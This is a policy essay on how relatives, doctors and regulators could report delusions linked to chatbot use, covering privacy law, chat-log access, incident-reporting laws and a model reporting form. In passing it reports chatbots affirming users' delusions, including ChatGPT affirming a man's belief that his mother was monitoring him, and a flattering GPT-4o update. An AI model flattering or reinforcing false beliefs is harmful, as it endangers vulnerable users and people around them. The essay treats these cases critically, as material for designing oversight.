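Deciding when an alert is justified is hard. In September 2025 OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Threats to other people raise the same problem. OpenAI banned an account in June 2025 without alerting the police. Its owner opened another account, and in February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small Canadian town. Sam Altman later wrote that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). An anonymous surveillance report could not have led the police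 to her.

A surveillance form should therefore state that nobody will act on it urgently, and give an emergency number. Otherwise Martin's sister might send it on a Friday night and wait for someone to come, or not send it because she thought it would bring the police.

### What an American clinician may disclose

The main American medical privacy rules, under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), apply to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the contractors who handle their records. They do not apply to relatives, so a sister can tell a doctor or a regulator what she saw. They also do not normally apply to a chatbot's provider when someone uses an ordinary consumer account.

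A doctor usually needs a patient's written authorisation to send identifiable information to outsiders for purposes unrelated to care or payment. But HIPAA has an exception for public health. HHS's *Disclosures for Public Health Activities*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, describes two relevant uses of it:

- A doctor may report to a public health authority that has legal authority to collect such reports, such as a state health department.
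- A doctor may report to a company about a product that the FDA regulates and for which the company is responsible.

In both cases the doctor should generally disclose only the minimum necessary. A neurologist who suspects that pramipexole has caused gambling can contact the manufacturer without asking the patient. The same would be true of an AI app that the FDA regulates as a medical device. A general-purpose chatbot usually isn't one, so a psychiatrist can't use this part of the exception to send OpenAI a patient's details.

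A health department could still receive an identifiable report if the law authorised it to collect cases of this kind. The FDA is also a public health authority, but its power to collect reports on a product it does not regulate is doubtful. The FTC's job is consumer protection, and the AI Incident Database is a private project, so neither is an obvious recipient.

The doctor can send anyone a report that no longer identifies the patient. HIPAA's standard method is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, account numbers and all dates more exact than a year. That would remove much of what an analyst needs. "April 2025" would become "2025", so the analyst couldn't tell whether the patient fell ill before or after the GPT-4o update. Naming a model version that was live for only a few days might reveal the date again.

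A better option for doctors is what HIPAA calls a limited data set, which leaves out names and account numbers but can keep exact dates and the patient's town. The recipient must use it for research, public health or health care operations, and must sign an agreement not to identify or contact the patients. HHS allows a public health authority to prepare the limited data set it will receive. A university could collect chatbot cases this way, although state laws may add restrictions.

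HIPAA has separate rules for alerts. A doctor may warn someone who can prevent a serious and imminent threat. If a patient is incapacitated, the doctor may also share relevant information with relatives involved in the patient's care when this is in the patient's interests.

### Health data in Europe and Britain

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British version treat health information as "special category" data, which organisations may use only if an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, and another covers public health, including the safety of medicines and medical devices.

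Drug regulators rely on the public-health exception, but they also need an ordinary legal basis for using personal data. Ireland's medicines regulator, the HPRA, relies on a legal obligation, while the MHRA's *Privacy Policy* cites the agency's public task. Since neither regulator relies on consent, a lack of consent does not make a report unlawful. The MHRA's policy encourages reports from friends and relatives and allows anyone to report on someone else's behalf, but the scheme's reporting instructions mention the other person's permission. The MHRA could help relatives by explaining what to do when someone is too ill to give permission.

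The public-health exception applies only if there is a basis in law and safeguards such as professional secrecy. In Britain, the person responsible for the data must be a health professional or owe a legal duty of confidentiality. A volunteer support group might not qualify. If it doesn't, it could need the affected person's explicit consent or have to rely on the rules for research.

A provider that wants to search its logs for signs of psychosis has a similar problem, because an inference that a user is manic is itself health data. The provider cannot rely on the legal duty that drug companies have to monitor medicines. It could ask users for explicit consent, but under the GDPR a line in the terms of use would not be enough. In the United States, OpenAI has argued that a user who sued over privacy had agreed to its terms and privacy policy, which mention disclosing prompts to third parties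 (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). Two other users allege in a proposed class action that "strangers" at outside companies read millions of chats without consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

British law offers a separate basis for alerts. An organisation may use health data to protect an adult who is at risk of harm and whose care needs leave them unable to protect themselves. It may do this without consent if asking for consent would undermine the protection.

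The GDPR does not apply to relatives' purely personal or household activity, so Martin's sister can keep a diary of his sleep and discuss it with their mother. In 2003 the EU's highest court ruled that this exemption did not cover a public web page on which Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer, had named her colleagues and mentioned that one had injured her foot. A Reddit post that named Martin and described his delusions could break the law for the same reason. A confidential report to a regulator is much easier to defend.

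### Must anyone tell Martin?

An organisation that obtains someone's personal data from another person must normally tell them within a month what it holds, why, and where the information came from. This could be dangerous when the person being told is paranoid. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes Stein-Erik Soelberg, an American who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025. He had believed that she was monitoring him, and ChatGPT had affirmed the belief. A letter telling someone in his position that his mother had supplied information about him would seem to confirm that belief.

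The GDPR has exceptions to this duty. An organisation need not notify someone if:

- the person already has the information;
- notice is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the purpose of collecting the data;
- the law expressly requires the organisation to obtain or disclose the data, and protects the person's interests;
- professional secrecy requires confidentiality.

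A regulator that holds only "M., male, 34" cannot contact Martin, and the GDPR does not require it to identify him just to do so. It should still publish a general notice explaining how it uses reports. A provider that has linked the sister's report to his account can contact him easily, so it would need another reason to delay notifying him.

Before the GDPR, drug companies dealt with this problem by asking reporters to tell the patient. ABPI's *Guidance notes on UK data protection in post-marketing pharmacovigilance* (2013), written for the British drug industry, advised that companies did not need consent from either the patient or the reporter. But when a health professional sent the report, the company was to remind them to inform the patient. Doctors can choose a safer moment to do this than an automatic letter allows, although some will never do it.

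### Who can get the chat logs?

The provider holds the logs, and the user can normally read, export or delete them. According to *Deleting your ChatGPT account*, OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days unless it has already de-identified them or must keep them for security or legal reasons. If Martin deletes his chats on the day he enters hospital, the evidence may be gone before he is well enough to want it.

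Martin's sister has few ways to get the logs while he is ill. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, which tracks companies' terms, quotes an OpenAI policy that lets some users act through an agent who has authority such as "signed written permission", but Martin would have to sign while he still thought nothing was wrong. A court or an existing power of attorney might give his sister authority instead, but in English law someone who lacks insight into an illness may still have the capacity to make a particular decision. If she guessed his password, she could be committing an offence under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, even if she did it out of worry. The police could request the logs from OpenAI, which will give user data to governments through valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). That policy does not cover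 requests from private litigants.

After a death, the GDPR no longer protects the user's data, but the family does not automatically gain a right to it. In most American states, executors can obtain the contents of a dead person's electronic communications only if that person had agreed, for instance in a will. It is unclear whether conversations with a chatbot count as such communications. Some companies have a stated procedure for handling requests. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considers requests about dead or incapacitated users from people with legal documents showing their authority.

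Families have therefore turned to the courts. Suzanne Adams' estate alleges that OpenAI refused to provide the full history of her son Soelberg's chats. Soelberg had posted hours of videos of himself scrolling through the chats, but Collins and colleagues report that the public ones include no specific discussion of killing her or himself. The missing messages might strengthen or weaken the case against ChatGPT. Adams never used ChatGPT, so her estate can't request the logs as records of her own account.

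OpenAI can use logs in its own defence. In the lawsuit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI attached excerpts from his conversations to a court document, according to Dataconomy (2025). An investigator would want the complete conversation rather than excerpts chosen by either side.

In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, OpenAI asked the court to keep the killer's logs secret, but on 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California ordered their release, except for material on weapons and explosives. CP24 reports that OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts disclosure of users' communications, but had not shown that it applied to ChatGPT. The decision concerned documents in a court case, so it gives other relatives no general right to see logs. But it shows that a judge can make very private conversations public after the user's death.

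Courts can also order disclosure in a less intrusive form. In a case newspaper companies brought over AI training, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified logs under a protective order, which restricts their use (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)). Researchers studying delusions might accept similar terms. But someone who has typed his life story into the chat may still be identifiable without his name, and de-identified logs can't be matched to hospital records unless someone keeps a code that links them.

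### The case for reporting, and the case against

A scheme that required consent would miss most people who lack insight, at least until they recovered, and they may be the people in most danger. Even John Stuart Mill, a strong defender of individual liberty, thought a bystander was justified in pulling a man back from an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since the man did not want to fall in the river. Mill would have allowed more interference with someone who was delirious or too absorbed to reflect.

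Mill's argument supports alerts better than surveillance reports, because a surveillance report does not stop Martin from doing anything and may never help him. It uses information about his illness to protect other people, as doctors' reports of infections do. Some of those people, like Adams, may not be users. Protecting them is a good reason to collect the report, but it gives little reason to include Martin's name.

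Critics can reply that Martin is entitled to decide who hears about the worst weeks of his life. If his sister says he objects only because he is ill, his objection counts as further evidence that he is ill, and he cannot win the argument. Stigma may also outlast the illness, and a record of psychosis could harm him in a custody dispute or at work even if the diagnosis was wrong. If users believed their chats might lead to a report, some would stop confiding in the chatbot and might not confide in anyone else.

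Reports can also be malicious. A husband in a bitter divorce might report his wife as deluded so that he can cite the report in court. A scheme can reduce this incentive by issuing no findings about individuals, but the MHRA says in its policy that it may have to disclose personal data under a court order. A scheme would have much less to disclose if it never held the wife's name.

Unusual beliefs are the hardest problem. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and treated a desire to reform society as a symptom. Psychiatrists now generally do not count a belief as a delusion if the person's culture or subculture shares it. This protects established religions, but it does not settle whether a few thousand people online who believe that a chatbot has awakened are founding a religion or reinforcing one another's delusions. European law also treats religious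 beliefs and political opinions as special category data, so a report that a woman receives prophecies from ChatGPT may reveal her faith as well as her health.

These objections are strong reasons to limit alerts to serious danger. They are weaker against a surveillance report that nobody can trace to Martin, though producing one takes some care.

### Making a report hard to trace

A form can start by collecting less information about the patient. An age or a set of initials could be enough to describe them, as in drug reports. The 2013 industry guidance recommended removing patients' names, contact details and hospital numbers once companies no longer needed them. A chatbot form could also ask mostly about events such as lost sleep or spending, which a relative can report without deciding whether a belief is false. The form would still need a brief description of the belief, because otherwise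 analysts could not tell a delusion from a gambling problem.

Doctors can use pseudonyms. MHRA's *What to include in your Yellow Card of an adverse drug reaction* suggests a number that identifies the patient to the doctor but not to the agency. The MHRA can quote the number if it has a question, and the doctor can look up the patient. The guidance says this does not breach confidentiality. However, information that someone can link back to a patient may still be personal data. Vision Health's *Creating a Yellow Card Report via the Drug Allergy and Intolerance Screen*, a help page for GP software, is therefore too simple in stating that doctors need no consent because reports contain no identifiable information. The doctor can lawfully report without consent in either case, but data protection rules continue to apply.

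A pseudonym works less well when the report comes from Martin's sister than when it comes from a doctor. A doctor may have 2,000 patients, but his sister may have only one brother, so her name nearly identifies him. The scheme could store her contact details separately and show them only to the staff who make follow-up calls. Martin's story could identify him too. A town might have 300 men aged 34 but only one surveyor who has told his colleagues that he can open every bank vault in the world. The provider could find him even more easily by searching its logs for "vault". The MHRA sends reports about medical devices to their manufacturers, and a scheme that did the same for chatbots should remove distinctive details first.

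Removing too much identifying information would bring back the problem of duplicates. One solution is for each reporter to enter Martin's full name and date of birth. Software would immediately use a secret key to turn these into a code, then delete them. Reports from his sister and his doctor would have the same code, so analysts could match them without learning who he was. Anyone with the key could check whether a particular person was in the database, so a separate organisation should hold it. If a reporter misspelt his name, the code would be different and the match would fail.

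Martin should also have a chance to respond after he recovers. His sister or doctor could give him the report's reference number so that he can add his own account or correct a date. The man in Shah and Morrin's case report similarly described his drug-induced episode in his own words. Martin might want the whole report deleted. The MHRA keeps reports for at least ten years after a medicine leaves the market, but it may remove personal identifiers on request. Removing identifiers protects him and keeps the reported harm in the data, though he may still resent being included.

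### Consent given while well

People who have been ill before can make some of these decisions in advance. In a psychiatric advance directive, a person records while well how they want to be treated in a future crisis, and often names someone to speak for them. Some people also use the directive to instruct doctors to overrule their later refusal. In a British survey by Gergel and colleagues (2021), 82% of 565 people with bipolar disorder supported these self-binding directives. Many of them knew from experience how differently they would think when unwell.

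Few people write a directive without help. In 2006 Swanson and colleagues reported that between 4% and 13% of psychiatric outpatients in five American cities had one, although at least two-thirds in each city wanted one. In a separate trial by the same group, 61% of patients offered a guided session completed a directive, compared with 3% of those not offered one.

A directive for chatbot use could name who may report, what they may disclose and when they should tell the person about the report. But someone who has never been psychotic has little reason to write one. In the Vanderbilt study, 17 of the 28 patients were in their first episode, which leaves 11 who might have prepared for another. If 13% of those 11 had written a directive, one or two patients would have been covered, and even at 61%, only about seven would have been. Providers could reach more people by offering the choice to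 every user, as a setting next to OpenAI's Trusted Contact.

Martin might also cancel the arrangement while ill. His sister may regard this as a symptom, but he may simply no longer trust her. Self-binding directives give priority to the earlier decision, but an interest in prime numbers, his only symptom so far, is weak grounds for overriding the later one.

Martin could agree in advance that, if his sister asks, the provider will save a sealed copy of his recent chats even if he deletes them. Neither she nor a researcher could read it. After he recovered, he could open, share or destroy it, so no one would have to choose between his earlier and later wishes about the logs. A court might still order the copy's release, as one did for the Tumbler Ridge logs, so he should know about that risk before he agrees.

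## Who must report today, and what systems have been proposed?

Privacy law lets Martin's sister report on him, but she also needs somewhere to send the report. Britain, the European Union and some American states now require certain AI companies to report serious harm. Most of these duties concern medical products or disasters, so they usually don't cover a delusion that grows in conversation with a general-purpose chatbot.

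### Medical devices

Companies that make medical devices for the British market must report serious incidents to the MHRA, under rules that the government tightened on 16 June 2025. The MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) describes examples that the agency added to its guidance for makers of mental health software, including an AI therapy chatbot "enabling suicidal thoughts or delusions". The regulator therefore already treats this harm as reportable if the chatbot is a medical device.

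Whether a chatbot counts as a medical device depends on its intended purpose. *MHRA issues new guidance for people using mental health apps and technologies*, from the British counselling society NCPS, lists products that claim to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition as examples of medical devices. These devices must meet safety standards and carry a CE or UKCA mark. Other mental health apps count as wellbeing or lifestyle products.

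Suppose two apps run the same language model, and each tells a sleepless user that his discovery is real. One is marketed as a treatment for anxiety and the other as a companion. If both users have breakdowns, only the maker of the anxiety app has to report it to the MHRA. Intended purpose is a sensible way to decide which products need clinical evidence, but it is a poor predictor of where delusions will arise, since someone like Martin may start out working on a spreadsheet.

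Martin's sister could send a Yellow Card about a therapy chatbot. The MHRA, for which Humphreys and colleagues did their research, has edited the Yellow Card website to make this clearer. If she reported a general-purpose chatbot instead, medical device rules would not require its provider to investigate or reply.

Asking for reports may not produce many. Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme* describes the MHRA's request that GPs report errors by AI tools, including tools that write up appointments. The request covers any event that "caused (or almost caused) an injury" or affected someone's treatment or diagnosis. At the time, a search of the MHRA's database found no reports about these note-taking tools, although the Royal College of GPs knew that the tools could invent details. One GP commented that he would not report a mistake he had corrected in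 his own first draft, so he saw no reason to report one by an AI.

Clinical trials could reveal some harms before a product goes on sale, but in a review that the MHRA cites, only 26% of digital mental health trials reported adverse events in their main results paper. *Identifying, Monitoring, and Reporting Adverse Events in Digital Mental Health* (Gomez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed a minimum standard for British trials.

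American device rules also depend on intended use. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. An injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent impairment or needs treatment to prevent permanent impairment. Unlike the FDA's definition for drugs, this one does not automatically include every hospital stay. Relatives can report voluntarily through MedWatch.

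### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act defines harm more broadly. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to health or certain other kinds of damage. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a serious psychological disease as harm to health if it stops a person from carrying on significant activities, including day-to-day functioning, and also counts a condition that requires a hospital stay.

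The draft's test for causation is stricter than the one for drugs. An incident counts as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened in the same form without it. A drug company has to report a serious reaction if a causal link is reasonably possible. The case of Ms A, the San Francisco patient who had lost sleep and was taking a stimulant, might therefore meet the drug standard but not the AI one. A provider might also argue that no incident had occurred, because the draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a chatbot that agrees with its user may be behaving much as it was trained to.

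These rules cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or score people for credit. A general-purpose chatbot does not normally qualify. The EU has also delayed the duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of violations of fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries.

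Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* explains how these companies can comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter.

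The code comes closer than any other current rule to requiring a chatbot company to consider a report from Martin's sister. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign it must look for incidents in news stories, research papers and incident databases. They must also give users and third parties clear ways to report incidents. A company has two to 15 days to tell the authorities, depending on severity. It must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

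But the company still decides whether her account describes a serious incident. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, but their published channels don't suit her well. It is also unclear how far the duty extends. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that the AI Act may not have required. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

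### American state laws

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage. Members of the public may also report, but Martin's delusion would not qualify as a critical safety incident.

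California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, covers products that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, regardless of the company's size. As signed in October 2025, it requires operators to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027. Each report must include the number of times the operator referred users to crisis services and its procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The totals would exclude a user who never receives a crisis referral, such as one who talks only about prime numbers. People injured by a violation can sue, but the law doesn't create a way for relatives to report harm.

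New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is also aimed at catastrophes. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

| Rule | Who must report, and how soon | Would it cover Martin's case? | Can his sister report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British device rules | Device makers, usually within 15 days | Only if the chatbot has a medical purpose | Yes, by Yellow Card |
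| US device rules | Device makers, usually within 30 days | Only if the chatbot is a device and the injury is serious | Yes, through MedWatch |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | Providers, within 15 days, or 10 after a death | Not normally | She can complain that a company broke the Act |
| EU rules for the most powerful models | Model providers, within 2 to 15 days under the code | Possibly, if the provider thinks a causal link is likely | To the provider, if it follows the code |
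| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | No | Yes, but only about critical safety incidents |
| California SB 243 | Companion-chatbot operators, once a year | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, within 72 hours | No | The reporting duty covers developers only |

Martin lives in Britain, so the other rows of the table show what would apply if he lived in the place concerned. Under the systems in the table, a relative has no clear right to put a delusion linked to an ordinary chatbot on an official record.

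Most of the deadlines also start only when the company learns of the incident, so a provider that never looks for delusions may have nothing to report. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 cases from the AI Incident Database and found that an organisation's own monitoring had detected only 24 (5%). The true share is probably higher, because problems that companies find and fix privately rarely reach the press.

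Mumtaz and colleagues also found no evidence of a formal report in 82.9% of the cases to which the AI Act's high-risk reporting rule would apply. This doesn't show that companies broke the law, because the rule is not yet in force. The team also used software to search news accounts for signs of reporting, so it would have missed confidential reports.

### Who would run a better system?

Four proposals address parts of this gap:

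- Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend a government system that developers must report to and users may report to. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had asked for advice on regulating AI.
- Dai and colleagues propose "aggregated individual reporting", in which an organisation collects people's experiences of one AI system over time and acts when they form a pattern.
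- *Digital Adverse Events* offers a vocabulary. It defines such an event as an unintended negative outcome, such as a change in thinking, mood, behaviour or relationships, that is associated in time with using a digital system.
- The people whom Humphreys and colleagues interviewed wanted mental health apps to include a reporting channel of their own.

The proposals differ on who should receive the reports. Bommasani and colleagues want a government agency to run the system and share reports with other agencies that have relevant expertise and powers. A state health department might then see a cluster of psychosis cases that a technology regulator would not know how to interpret. Most participants in the app study thought reports should go first to the developer, which could fix a fault fastest, and later to a regulator. They compared this with complaining to a bank before going to an ombudsman.

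Dai and colleagues leave open who should run the reporting system. The company that runs the AI system knows when it released each version and can withdraw one immediately, but it may ignore the findings or keep them secret. An outside body can use publicity or the courts, but has little information beyond the reports. A large customer, such as a hospital that buys an AI note-taking tool, doesn't control the product, but it can change how staff use it and put pressure on the supplier.

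Two American systems could serve as models for combining these strengths. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from such patterns. Analysts at the vaccine reporting system VAERS focus instead on patterns across reports. They look for side effects that are reported unusually often, and have found several.

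A chatbot scheme would need to require providers to respond and also search for patterns. Without an answer from the provider, an outside analyst may never learn which version Martin was using. But an answer about Martin alone would not show whether that version had affected anyone else. An independent body that could do both would be the best fit for harms that users cannot see.

### How would each proposal handle a user without insight?

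Dai and colleagues' system lets people report when they "feel that they may have experienced something problematic". Martin does not feel this. But Dai and colleagues also suggest that the "affected population", meaning the people entitled to report, could include a user's friends and family. One of their sample reports could have come from a relative of someone with a delusion: "the model has been telling my partner that they are a 'chosen one'".

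Their own sketch of a reporting system for ChatGPT is more restrictive. OpenAI would run it, and only users could report, by sending a transcript and notes. Martin's sister would meet neither requirement. A system for reporting delusions should accept reports from the broader population and make the transcript optional.

The California proposal lets the public report but does not discuss people who cannot recognise harm. Its mandatory reporting may help these people more. Bommasani and colleagues point out that reports are accurate only if the people reporting are equipped to monitor for the event. A chatbot's developer would therefore need to search conversations for signs of delusion. This does not require the user's insight, but it creates false alarms and privacy problems.

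*Digital Adverse Events* only requires an event to be associated in time with the technology, so nobody needs to have recognised a cause. The preprint classifies events by type of symptom, presumed mechanism, severity, the user's vulnerability and the system's features. A relative can supply facts for most of these categories, but an assessor who has read the conversation should judge the presumed mechanism. If the sister had to choose between "the chatbot caused it" and "the chatbot made it worse", her guess would look like a finding.

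Participants in the app study wanted relatives and health professionals to be able to report for users with serious mental health conditions, but strongly expected that the user would have to consent. Requiring consent would exclude Martin when he most needed someone to report for him. Some participants suggested an app could encourage new users to choose a friend to help them judge whether it was working. Like OpenAI's Trusted Contact, this would help only people who had set it up while well.

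One participant knew somebody whose therapy app had given worrying advice. "Alarm bells were going for a lot of people in their life," the participant said, but the therapist was in another country and it was hard to know how to report it. Since several people had apparently noticed a problem, a channel for relatives might have been more useful than another question to the user.

Another idea from the study is to ask people about their experience when they cancel or uninstall an app. Participants expected most people to ignore the question, but someone who deletes a chatbot after a breakdown may have regained enough insight to answer. Teenagers said they were extremely unlikely to report harm through a separate website and more likely to tell a teacher. Reporting forms should therefore accept reports from teachers as well as relatives.

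### What would make someone act?

In aggregated individual reporting, the organisation decides in advance what pattern would lead to action. For a chatbot, this might be a sequential test showing that one version accounts for too many delusion reports. The action could range from closer investigation to withdrawing the version.

Dai and colleagues argue that counting matters by comparing two public responses to ChatGPT in spring 2025. On X, likes and reposts quickly showed that many people had noticed the flattery in a ChatGPT update, and OpenAI withdrew the update. On Reddit, people described relatives' "spiritual delusions" in long individual stories, which did not lead to a similar response. The team suspects this was partly because there was no visible total. That is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because withdrawing one update was also much easier than preventing delusions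 that had developed over weeks. OpenAI did address psychosis and mania in its October 2025 estimates.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a short list of tightly defined harms, then reviewing the reports regularly and widening the list if new problems appear. They do not set a numerical threshold. For chatbots, the list could begin with four events that relatives can observe without diagnosing anyone: deaths, psychiatric hospital stays, police contact and loss of work during or soon after heavy use.

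Staff should use a list like this to decide which reports to read first, not which to accept. The app study's participants wanted a single channel for good and bad experiences because they thought more people would use it. A single channel would also give analysts the ordinary complaints they need for comparison.

### Martin's case on a model form

The form below combines these ideas. It opens with an emergency number and a warning that nobody will act on the report urgently. The questions about behaviour come before those about the chatbot. The dates and answers are invented.

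| Question | Martin's sister's answer | How the analyst uses it |
|---|---|---|
| How do you know the person, and when did you last see them? | He's my brother. I saw him yesterday. He lives alone. | Knows that she cannot see what he does most nights |
| What have you seen or heard yourself? | He's thinner, talks very fast and says he can open every bank vault in the world. | Codes weight loss, rapid speech and a possible delusion |
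| What have other people told you? | His manager says he missed two site visits. | Marks this as second-hand |
| When was he last well, and what changed first? | He was fine at dinner on 1 March. He cancelled on 22 March, and on 5 April he told me he'd been up all night. | Dates the start to March, not to the day of the report |
| What else could explain it? | Our uncle has bipolar disorder. I don't know about drugs. | Records an alternative cause and an unknown |
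| Which AI products does he use, and how much? | He reads to me from one app, whose name I've given. I don't know the version or the hours. | Asks the provider which versions it was running in March |
| Do the conversations still exist? | They're on his phone, but he won't let me read them. | Sends her a reference number that he can use later |
| Has anyone else reported this, or is a lawyer involved? | His doctor might report it. No lawyer. | Checks for a duplicate |

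The independent body keeps the sister's report because she named a general-purpose chatbot. If she had named a therapy app with a medical purpose, the scheme would have forwarded the report to the MHRA. A coder classifies the symptoms without seeing the product's name, and the presumed mechanism stays blank.

The body then writes to the provider with the app, the country, the approximate dates and the type of event, but leaves out Martin's age and the bank vaults, which might identify him. The provider has 15 days to list the versions it was offering in Britain in March and say whether it has received similar reports. If it was testing two versions at once, the analyst records both. For a user in an EU country, the letter would also make it harder for the provider to argue later that it didn't know about the case.

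The analyst would probably grade the link as "possible", because Martin's family history and lost sleep offer other explanations. The next statistical test would include his case with the other reports on that version, but one such report would not justify withdrawing it. If Martin went into hospital the following week, his sister could add this to the report, and a clinician would read the whole file and phone her.

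Martin might recover by July and use the reference number to add his own account. Suppose his saved messages show that the chatbot first called his pattern "revolutionary" on 9 March, four days before his first sleepless night. That timing would make the chatbot a more likely contributor, though the grade might stay the same. If Martin agreed to share the messages, the provider would also have an exact date and reply to investigate.

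### Cost, floods of reports and company resistance

Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the American cybersecurity agency CISA will spend billions of dollars over ten years handling mandatory incident reports. They think the benefits are likely to be far greater, but those benefits come from preventing expensive cyberattacks. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for chatbot-associated delusions.

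Reading the reports need not be the main expense. If a chatbot scheme received 101,000 reports a year, as the MHRA did for drugs in 2024–25, and each took half an hour to read, the work would occupy about 30 full-time staff. A new scheme would probably receive far fewer. Follow-up calls, clinical reviews and studies would cost more per case, so the scheme should reserve them for severe cases and strong signals. The government could save money by adding chatbots to an existing system such as Yellow Card, though this would probably need a change in the law.

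Critics also worry about floods of reports, many of them mistaken or malicious. Dai and colleagues mention "review bombing", in which crowds post hostile reviews to damage a product. A documentary or lawsuit could also cause a surge of reports, without any malice. Duplicate checks, follow-up calls and clinical examination of a random sample would limit these problems, and software could sort the routine complaints.

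However, underreporting may be the more serious problem. Bommasani and colleagues note that compliance is low even when reporting vaccine reactions is mandatory. In the app study, one participant would not complain about a free service because "you just don't feel like you're entitled to anything". Most participants doubted that a regulator could force a developer to change anything. A scheme could reduce that doubt by publishing what providers did after each signal.

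Companies may resist because reports could drive users away or help people sue them. Voluntary cooperation has a mixed record. In 2021 the Mozilla Foundation published a study based on recommended YouTube videos that volunteers regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never said the study had changed its algorithm. Independent projects also struggle to survive. UberCheats, a browser extension that helped couriers check whether Uber had underpaid them, no longer exists.

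A legal duty to answer would be more reliable than goodwill, and its wording could reduce some of the resistance. American rules on drugs and devices provide that a company's report is not an admission that its product caused the harm. A chatbot law could include the same provision. In the United States, companies might also argue that compulsory reporting violates their freedom of speech. Bommasani and colleagues explain that courts are more likely to uphold a requirement to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. A list of model versions and release dates should meet that standard more easily than an opinion on whether a chatbot caused someone's psychosis.

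As a compromise, they also suggest that a developer could be exempt from some mandatory reporting if it tested its product thoroughly before release and published a summary. This exemption would be risky for this kind of harm. OpenAI's tests did not stop the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and a delusion that takes six weeks to develop is unlikely to appear in a short test. Developers should therefore still have to report such cases after release.
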